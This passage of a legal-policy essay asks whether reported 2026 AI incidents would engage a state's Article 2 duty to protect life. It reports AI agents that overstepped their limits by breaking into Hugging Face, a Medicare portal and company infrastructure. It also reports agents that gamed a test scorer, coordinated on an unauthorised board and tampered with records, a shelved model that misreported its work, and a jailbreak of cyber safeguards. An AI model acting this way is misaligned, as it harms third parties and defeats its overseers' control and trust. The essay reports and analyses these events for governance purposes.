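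OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI staff to agents that had gained control of part of the company's own infrastructure. On 20 July the staff found evidence that its agents were probably behind the Hugging Face intrusion too. The company told Hugging Face, stopped the tests and announced the incident the next day. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

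### What the agents were trying to do

METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack.

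METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked, although early reports had said that they wanted to steal the answers to the test. ExploitGym accidentally included some impossible tasks, and agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Within hours they could generate the code that each agent was supposed to capture as proof of success. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the code, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about how to fool it. METR understands that OpenAI never built this check, so submitting the generated code would have worked.

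Some agents had other reasons for joining. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in his summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that agents also searched for solutions to particular tasks and for shared login details. He adds that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task.

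This account is somewhat reassuring about the danger to life, since a heart monitor contains nothing that would help an agent pass a hacking test. But agents also do other work, and one researching medicine or health spending has a reason to look in a health system.

The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools, which they described as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 long records. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or repairs, so the evidence that the problem is fixed comes mostly from the company itself.

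### The Medicare portal and other intrusions

An OpenAI agent entered a government health system three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that it retrieved non-public data and created a small test file on the server. The portal held combined statistics about medical services, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

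According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion.

Other developers have had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during testing, and iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data* notes that none of the companies had noticed. The Ukrainian news site bzh.life reports in *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May. India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, said in October that several AI developers had told it their agents had read personal data and confidential records at Indian organisations.

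OpenAI has continued to find incidents in its records. It disclosed six in September, and *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports four more in October, two of which the company rated "critical". On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the agent never ran them. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

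### What the incidents prove

These events show that AI agents sometimes enter real systems without permission and that the developer may not notice for weeks. The main attacker at Hugging Face was an unreleased model that only a few employees used. Until July a government might have assumed that such a model posed little danger to the public.

The incidents provide much less evidence about whether the next one will kill someone. An intrusion leads to a death only if the agent reaches a system that someone's life depends on and disrupts it before anyone can step in. The known cases involved software, websites and databases, so they provide evidence for the intrusion and almost none for the later steps.

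More than 80 incidents have passed without a death, but that is too few to show that the danger is negligible. If the incidents were independent and equally dangerous, and each had a 3.7% chance of killing someone, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no deaths in 80. The real chance per incident is probably far lower, because so few of the targets had anything to do with keeping people alive. For the same reason, we can infer little from these incidents about what would happen in a hospital. A death might also go unrecognised for some time, as when a London hospital trust took a year to confirm that the Synnovis attack had contributed to one.

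In *Osman*, the European Court of Human Rights discounted the vandalism partly because none of it threatened life. The break-in at Hugging Face was much more serious, and nobody doubts who was responsible, but it did not threaten life either, which weakens it as evidence of a danger to life.

A claimant also has to identify the source of the danger. OpenAI has switched off the research model, but California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described a more lasting source when he sued the company on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. On this view the danger comes from OpenAI's testing operation, as it came from the rubbish tip in Istanbul. The evidence includes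 the failures between May and July, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI developer has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state is also relying on consumer protection and public nuisance law, so it does not have to show that anyone's life was in danger.

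### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose that in July the agents had broken into a hospital in a member state, and everything else had happened as it did. If they had only read files, the harm would have been to patients' privacy. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) also emphasises this harm when discussing unauthorised agents in hospitals.

As with human intruders, lives would be in danger once the agents controlled something the staff could not do without, such as the system that reports urgent blood tests. The agents would not have to intend harm. On 4 July agents put OpenAI's own software store out of action simply by overusing it. The risk to patients would probably be real and immediate until somebody removed the agents. In the Hugging Face attack that period lasted about two and a half days. A state that learned of the danger a week later would have had nothing left to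 stop, unless there was reason to think the agents would return.

Now suppose the agents attacked Hugging Face again after OpenAI had promised governments that it had solved the problem. A second attack would make a third more likely and give good reason to distrust the company's promises. But copying a software company's code twice is no more dangerous to life than copying it once. In *Opuz* the earlier incidents counted for so much because they were themselves violent. So repetition alone would leave the risk to life below the threshold, although it would strengthen the case for stricter regulation.

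The answer would be similar if OpenAI had fixed nothing and kept running the same tests with the same models after 20 July. Another intrusion would then have been very likely, and the source of the danger would have been as constant as the methane in Istanbul. But nobody could have said whether the next target would be a hospital or another website, so nobody could have described who was exposed.

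The risk to life would probably be real and immediate, even before a second intrusion began, if agents had already broken into a hospital through a flaw that was still open. Suppose that agents had controlled a hospital's laboratory system during a test and had left when the test ended. The hospital has not fixed the flaw that let them in, and the developer plans to resume the test on Monday. This is plausible, because OpenAI resumed its tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over its software store. No agent is inside the hospital's network over the weekend, but the authorities can identify the hospital, the patients who need urgent tests, the way in and the likely time of the next intrusion. They would not have to predict anyone's intentions.

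The hospital could remove most of this danger by closing the flaw. A state that runs the hospital could order the repair itself, but it might have no power over tests in California. The repair would have to be complete, because criminals could use the same flaw. Aryan reports in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* that CERT-In found criminals using AI agents attacked Indian companies again, on a larger scale, after the companies made incomplete repairs.

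### How a state finds out

An operational duty also depends on what the authorities know, and in most of these cases they learned late. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and announced it before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. The Indian organisations noticed nothing. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Jason Kwon of OpenAI agrees that the Medicare breach might never have become known if the company had not reported it.

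Even when a company reports a problem, the warning can take time to reach someone who can act on it. OpenAI emailed its warning about the Medicare portal to a public mailbox for security tips. Staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, first looked at it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the impact as low and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September. None of this endangered anyone, but the same delays could be fatal if the email concerned a hospital's blood-testing system. Under Article 2, a court could well hold that the state ought to have known from when the email arrived, because it had invited the public to send such warnings to that mailbox.

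Journalists are another source. *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026) describes a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, which the company had not disclosed. Germany is bound by the Convention, and its authorities could have learned of this incident on their territory from the press.

Governments can also ask a developer whether its test agents have entered any hospital in the country. This raises a much smaller privacy problem than in Tumbler Ridge, where finding out who was in danger would have meant searching private conversations, because the relevant records are mostly of the developer's own tests. After the disclosures of 2026, a government that never asked would find it harder to plead ignorance, at least if a court applied the duty to make inquiries outside domestic violence. The answers might still be incomplete.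 Bonta says that OpenAI failed to provide detailed information on dozens of other incidents (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*).

### Laws that require a report

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives developers two days to make a first report on disrupted infrastructure, five on a serious cybersecurity breach and ten on a death, counted from when they learn that their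 model was involved.

If the Medicare portal had been in the EU and the breach had counted as serious, the five-day deadline would have expired on 16 August, 25 days before OpenAI sent its email. But no deadline would have helped during the 54 days when OpenAI did not know about the breach.

Two features of the Act could keep a warning from the government that needs it. The Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover an internal model like the main one used in the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, but Greenblatt attributes only about 5% of the activity to it. The second feature is that the AI Office is an EU body and the EU is not itself a party to the Convention, so a report that went only to the Office would not clearly give France or Poland knowledge of a risk. It would not reach Britain or Turkey unless somebody passed it on.

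California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If a developer discovers that such an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. That wording is close to the Article 2 test, but the 24-hour deadline applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, and a loss of control qualifies only if the model has caused death or bodily injury. The deadline might therefore not apply if agents had taken over a laboratory system but had not yet hurt anyone, which is when a warning would be most useful.

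Another part of the definition might cover them. It includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents' attempts to tamper with their own records come fairly close to this. But Greenblatt's finding that they rarely seemed to want to deceive people would help a developer argue that the rule did not apply.

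New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the general deadline to 72 hours. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told its parliamentary inquiry that they would welcome it. Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to learn more of the facts, and had since learned that it is better to send partial information early. For Article 2, the most useful early report would identify the organisation whose systems the agents had entered and whether the way in was still open.

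## Developers' own warnings: GPT-6.1 Astra and the calls to slow down

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach only after they had happened. In September 2026 it warned in advance, announcing that it would not release a new model because it had done badly in safety tests. That month, senior people in the industry also warned that AI development as a whole was moving too fast. Both warnings were public, so they bear on what a state knew or ought to have known. The warning about one model is more useful for Article 2, although OpenAI did not say that the model endangered anyone's life.

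### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October as the successor to GPT-6 Astra, but dropped the plan on 28 September, a day before its annual developer conference. In a Wall Street Journal interview carried by Mint in *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. She said it was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, she said, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even where this might be unsafe.

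The model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up on hard tasks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were an extreme case of persistence, since some had begun by looking for a way to pass impossible tasks.

Many news outlets covered the decision, but they all relied on OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* summarises the Journal's account and adds that OpenAI had not yet replied to Reuters' questions. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the Journal did not say which two safety evaluations the model had done worse on.

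OpenAI does not appear to have published the scores either, so outsiders know the model got worse but not by how much. It did publish a figure for the previous model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, based on the Hugging Face attack, that measures whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. If GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on the same test, its rate could have been 1% or 40%.

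Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* quotes several researchers who welcomed the decision but wanted more information. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, said companies should not make such choices without independent oversight. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said the information released so far did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Withholding a model may leave outsiders knowing less about it. OpenAI published a long account of its tests of the next version, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), when it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, but it seems to have published no such account of GPT-6.1 Astra.

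### The model inside the company

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra protected the people who would have used it in ChatGPT, but did not by itself stop OpenAI's staff from using it. The company does not appear to have said whether they did. Mint reports that many of the publicly known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never planned to release. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but that "when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar". Her remark suggests that a model can fail the standard for release and still be acceptable for internal use. That may be reasonable, because a company can watch a few hundred employees more closely than millions of customers.

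But the model's two faults are a particular problem inside a company. An agent that goes beyond its task may enter someone else's system, and if it also misreports what it did, its developer will find the intrusion later. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the Medicare breach, even though no such deception was reported. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's own analysis of the newer model raises the possibility that it might mislead researchers about experiments, and that research agents might have chances to obtain login details or model weights.

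OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models in September and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Cutting off access protects outsiders better than withholding a release, since an agent with no connection cannot reach a hospital's systems. But this depends on the isolation working, and it failed repeatedly between May and July.

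A European government that read about GPT-6.1 Astra therefore had reason to ask whether the model was still running, what tools it had, and whether it could reach the internet. The worst answers would have shown that the source of the danger still existed after the company announced its decision. That would not have been enough to establish a real and immediate risk to life, because nobody could have said which hospital or other vital service was exposed.

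### The calls to slow down

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". LBC's *UK 'ill-equipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI, committee warns* reports his worry that an AI-led swarm might be able to take over the whole internet in six to twelve months, which would be between March and September 2027. Elon Musk and Sam Altman supported his call to slow down. Days earlier Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned, warning that AI could kill all humans.

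Amodei's scenario is more precise than Coxon's warning because it includes a time period and an event. The event could kill people, since hospitals depend on networks. But the scenario concerns what AI may be able to do, so a claimant would still have to show which system would do it and who would die. It resembles the British cyber agency's forecast of AI-powered attacks on infrastructure by 2028, with an earlier date and a larger disaster. On its own, it describes a diffuse risk, as Coxon's warning does.

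Amodei and Coxon both had access to information that outsiders lack, and a government could have asked them for it. Amodei may have based his estimate of six to twelve months on tests of an existing model, or he may have extended a trend. If he relied on tests, the results could turn his general warning into a specific one. Coxon would be worth interviewing for the same reason, particularly if he had seen a model do something that the company had not disclosed. A hundred signatures on an open letter from employees show that a concern is common inside a company, but if all the signatories rely on the same forecast, they add little to the evidence for it.

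The British government could not claim to have missed the warnings. According to LBC, the Communities Secretary, Angela Rayner, said she was pleased that AI companies were talking about the threats. Two days after Amodei's essay, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reported that British regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release, a gap in current law that anyone can check. The report resembles the findings of the parliamentary commissions in Italy, though it concerns a missing power rather than a known pollutant. It would be most damaging to a government that later argued it had no legal power to act.

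### What makes a warning count

The expert report on the Istanbul rubbish tip suggests four questions about what a warning contains:

- Does the warning name a system?
- Does it explain how the system could cause a death?
- Does it say when the danger exists?
- Does it rely on tests that outsiders can repeat?

The most important detail is how the system could cause deaths, because without it a government cannot tell what to protect or whom to warn. The date is the least important, since no one has to forecast a danger that is present and continuing.

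OpenAI's statement about GPT-6.1 Astra names a system and refers to tests, but it does not explain how the system could cause deaths, and outsiders cannot check the results. OpenAI's earlier statement that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra had similar gaps, although AISI later tested that model. For GPT-6.1 Astra, a government would have to ask for the records.

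A reported failure is also better evidence than a reported success. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave well only for the test, so a good score could be misleading. But a model that misleads its users even when it may suspect a test is unlikely to stop in ordinary use.

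The speaker's access and interests matter too. An employee who has read the logs can describe what a model did, while a famous scientist outside the company may only be able to judge whether the description is plausible. A speaker with a product to sell usually has an interest in keeping people calm. OpenAI published its 0% figure for GPT-6 Astra on the model's launch page, but soon afterwards the model carried out unrequested attacks in AISI's simulations.

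### Marketing, lobbying and the cost of a warning

Sceptics argue that AI companies also have an interest in alarm, because calling their technology dangerously powerful advertises its power. Regulation may favour the companies that can afford to comply, and Barez warned that developers could capture it for their own benefit. Denis Newman-Griffis, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, told the Science Media Centre that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see". On this view, Amodei's essay gives a state little evidence of danger, because he might have written it whether or not the danger was real.

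The usual reply is that a warning is more credible if the speaker gives something up to make it. OpenAI gave up a launch just before the event where it had often presented new products. Coxon reportedly left Anthropic before his shares vested, so he probably gave up a good deal of money. These are better signs of sincerity than an essay by a chief executive whose company keeps building models.

How much a warning should raise concern depends largely on how often people would give it if nothing were wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger described in a warning is real. If companies shelve 60% of the models that have a serious fault and 10% of those that don't, news of a shelved model raises the chance to 40%. If executives would call for a slowdown 50% of the time when the danger is real and 40% of the time when it isn't, their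 call raises the chance only to about 12%.

It is unclear how much the shelving cost OpenAI. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, so it lost some weeks of sales rather than a generation of models. Bloomberg reports that it was also raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had delayed its stock market listing. After the Hugging Face incident, another serious one involving a new product might have damaged investors' confidence far more than a delay. OpenAI could therefore have had a commercial reason to withhold the model, but only if the model was likely to misbehave, so the decision is still decent evidence that the faults were real.

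Coxon may sincerely believe his warning and still be wrong, and a court would need evidence of a particular danger. Amodei also proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and both Anthropic and OpenAI committed to this. If the evaluators can publish their findings, governments will have less need to guess at the companies' motives.

### If OpenAI had released the model anyway

If OpenAI had published the same two findings in October and released GPT-6.1 Astra anyway, the public would have been exposed to a model that its own developer considered too unreliable to release. Most people would have used it for work in which a false report wastes time or money, so the release alone would not have created a real and immediate risk to life, which would have depended on where people used the model.

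A state hospital might use the model overnight to read blood results and page the on-call doctor when a result is dangerous. If the paging system failed 2% of the time, and the model wrongly reported reaching the doctor in 5% of those failures, a hospital with 20 urgent results a night would miss about one every 50 nights. Some of those patients could die before anyone noticed. The hospital could identify the system, the fault and the patients, and the risk would continue every night until someone changed the arrangement.

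OpenAI had warned in a published finding that the model's reports were sometimes false, so the hospital could not excuse itself by saying it had trusted them. The hospital could remove most of the danger by requiring the doctor to confirm each message, without waiting for OpenAI or a regulator. A state that had never told its hospitals about the finding would be in a weaker position than one that had warned them in October.

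Whether switching the model off is a reasonable measure also depends on how safe the previous arrangement was. If tired staff used to miss one urgent result every 20 nights, patients would be safer with the model, so switching it off would not be reasonable and the duty would be to fix the paging.

OpenAI has already released a model with a fault close to one of the two that stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Without the scores for the shelved model, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI had reduced the problem or decided to accept it. A hospital that uses GPT-6.2 Astra to pass on urgent messages has the same reason to require confirmation.

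### How staff can warn an authority

If a company hides a finding, a government may have to learn of it from an employee. California's SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the state's attorney general or a federal authority if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", which for deaths and injuries means more than 50 people killed or injured in a single incident, so the hospital's missed blood results would probably not qualify.

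EU law protects people who report breaches of EU law that they discover through their work, and the AI Act extends this to breaches of the Act. They can report directly to an authority, and can go public if a breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. But if a company can lawfully run a faulty model internally, an employee who reports it may not be protected, because the law covers only reports of breaches.

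British law fits Article 2 better. It protects a worker who reasonably believes that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered, even if nobody has broken the law and the danger is abroad. The worker still has to find the right regulator, and Britain has no single regulator for AI. The parliamentary committee wants the government to close this gap, among others.

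Most of the people who could give such a warning work in California. If one of them reports to the state's attorney general, European governments will learn of the danger only if an American official passes the report on.

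## The United States switches off Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, three months before OpenAI chose to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, the US government left Anthropic little choice but to withdraw two models. This was the first known case of a government forcing a frontier model offline worldwide. The government acted on national security grounds and did not invoke the right to life, and Article 2 does not bind the United States. But the case shows how quickly a state can stop an AI system, and the order can be compared with what Article 2 would require.

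### From a voluntary framework to a ban in ten days

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It told agencies to design a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, would decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release. The order ruled out any mandatory licence, as the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) also states. Agencies had until August to design the framework, so it did not exist when Anthropic released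 Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June.

Two days later Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, spoke to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, and its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon had already told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and Jassy stressed to Bessent that he was worried about every company's frontier models.

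The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. An Anthropic source told Axios that officials phoned at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). An official said that the government had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable 5. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone.

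The shutdown took less than five hours because both models ran on computers controlled by Anthropic or its cloud partners, and users accessed them over the internet without holding copies. Anthropic's other models kept working. A government could not withdraw an open-weight model in this way, because users can run their own copies. Lawfare reports that the defence contractor Palantir afterwards advised its customers to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate".

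A quick shutdown also depends on the company controlling its own systems. In July OpenAI's agents took over part of the company's infrastructure before its staff noticed. Later that summer Ted Lieu, a member of Congress, was promoting the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to build a shutdown mechanism into their AI systems, according to the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it*. Such a law might help when a developer has lost control of its systems, but Anthropic never lost control. Lutnick's order also appears to have left Anthropic's American staff free to keep using both models internally.

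### What the bypass showed

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of the Amazon report. The researchers prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its least capable models.

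Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but some outside experts supported it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that network defenders would normally ask. Cybersecurity experts also told the administration in an open letter that other leading models had the same problem.

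Government officials described the bypass as much more serious. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said it allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of Mythos through Fable 5. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads export control at the Commerce Department, told a congressional committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation (S&P Global, 2026). The government does not appear to have published that evaluation.

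If the bypass unlocked the full abilities of Mythos, the government could have settled much of this argument by showing Fable 5 completing an attack that GPT-5.5 could not. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, that nobody had shown the company such a result.

The bypass also does not explain why Lutnick included Mythos 5, which already lacked some of the safeguards that Amazon's researchers had got round and was available only to vetted partners. Officials may have been more worried about who those partners were. Herrera and Nolan report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved, and that officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. If so, the government used one order to address two different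 concerns.

### Why export law did not fit the danger

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule he cited covers military-intelligence users in specific countries, including Russia and China, but he applied it to foreign nationals from every country. He did not explain what military-intelligence use he feared.

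It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet is an export. American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable 5 user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or code. The Commerce Department could argue that a rival can collect a huge number of answers and train its own model on them, as Anthropic has warned. Rozenshtein thought the legal authority plausible, partly because some answers might count as controlled technology. That reason better supports a control on dangerous answers than a ban on all foreign use. A customer, Legion Legaltech, sued the government on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

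Even if the order was lawful, it was a poor match for the danger. Read literally, it would have let an American in Ohio keep using Fable 5 to attack a hospital through the bypass, while shutting out the security staff of a hospital in Lyon. The order cut off Americans too only because Anthropic could not tell its users apart. Lutnick had used a rule about foreigners to withdraw a product from everyone, and Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that he confirmed to Amodei that evening that taking the models offline was the goal.

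The order also shut out people who could have made the public safer. Some of the researchers Anthropic needed to repair the safeguard were foreign nationals. Organisations that used Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws in their own software lost access to it for at least two weeks. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* that export control was "very poorly suited" to the purpose because it kept the technology from allies who needed it for cyber defence.

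### Why only Anthropic

The government did not withdraw GPT-5.5 or any other rival model already on sale. An official told Axios that these models were not national security threats because none had reached the level of Mythos. That would be a good reason to treat Anthropic differently if the bypass had given users Mythos-level abilities, but according to Anthropic's evidence, it gave them only abilities that GPT-5.5 already offered.

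*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. That request came before the model's general release, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw a model that, by its own account, it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

The Trump administration also had a long-running dispute with Anthropic. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after Anthropic sought limits on military uses of its models. Within three days of the order, while both models were still offline, the Defence Secretary, Pete Hegseth, cited the episode as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out "forever". The government denied that the order was connected to the dispute. But a government that dislikes a company might act on weak evidence against it, so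 the order by itself is poor evidence that Fable 5 was dangerous.

Some of the criticism came from people who want more regulation. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but that this was the worst kind of licensing because the government had no agreed threshold and acted only after release. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, wrote on X that a functioning administration would simply have requested more tests or safeguards before release, according to Japan Today.

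Anthropic argued that governments "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments" through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Days before the order, Amodei had proposed a similar process with protection against political favouritism. The company's main objection was that recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would halt the whole industry, because nearly every model can be jailbroken to some degree.

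Sacks defended the order by saying that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown "would have never happened" if Anthropic had taken the report seriously. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything. Albergotti (2026) argues in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that Anthropic shares responsibility even if the government overreacted, because the company had said publicly in April that Mythos was too dangerous to release.

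The order is easier to defend as a precaution. On Friday afternoon, officials may not have known how far the bypass went. Leaving a dangerous model online over a weekend could have led to attacks that nobody could undo, while switching off a harmless one would mostly have caused inconvenience and lost money. That could justify suspending the model for a few days while experts tested the bypass. It is a much weaker justification for 18 days, because comparing Fable 5 with other models on the tasks in Amazon's report should not have taken long.

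### Whether the danger met the Article 2 test

If a member state had faced the same facts, two of the six questions would have had clear answers. Fable 5 was in public use, so any danger it posed already existed, unlike with GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been shelved. The authorities also knew about the bypass, because Amazon had told them and they had arranged to test it.

The evidence public at the time is much weaker on whether anyone was likely to die. A criminal would have had to learn the technique, find a useful flaw in a hospital's software, break in and disable something patients needed. Anthropic described the flaws in the demonstration as minor and already known. No one had reported an attacker using the bypass or named a hospital exposed to it. The reports also did not suggest that Fable 5's filters against help with biological weapons had failed. The risk to life was therefore diffuse,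 although it came from a specific model.

Suspending Fable 5 would probably not have reduced that risk by much either. If GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, a criminal who lost access to Fable 5 could have switched to GPT-5.5 the next day. On Anthropic's evidence, a claimant could not have called the suspension a reasonable measure.

The answer could be different if the officials' account was right. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. A simple bypass that gave the public those abilities would have removed the safeguards that the case for releasing Fable 5 depended on. The risk might then have become real and immediate if ransomware gangs had learned the bypass and could use it to attack software that hospitals were running. A court would judge a state on everything its officials knew, including unpublished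 tests, so a confidential evaluation could support a duty to act that outsiders would not know about.

Anthropic later proposed a scale for judging jailbreaks that would help to separate these two situations. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. On the public evidence, the bypass that Amazon found would score low for added ability and probably for breadth. It might score higher for ease of use, since Anthropic said that it essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The scale would still need to cover who could be hurt, because a jailbreak that scores highly on all four measures could threaten banks without threatening anyone's life.

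### What a proportionate halt would have added

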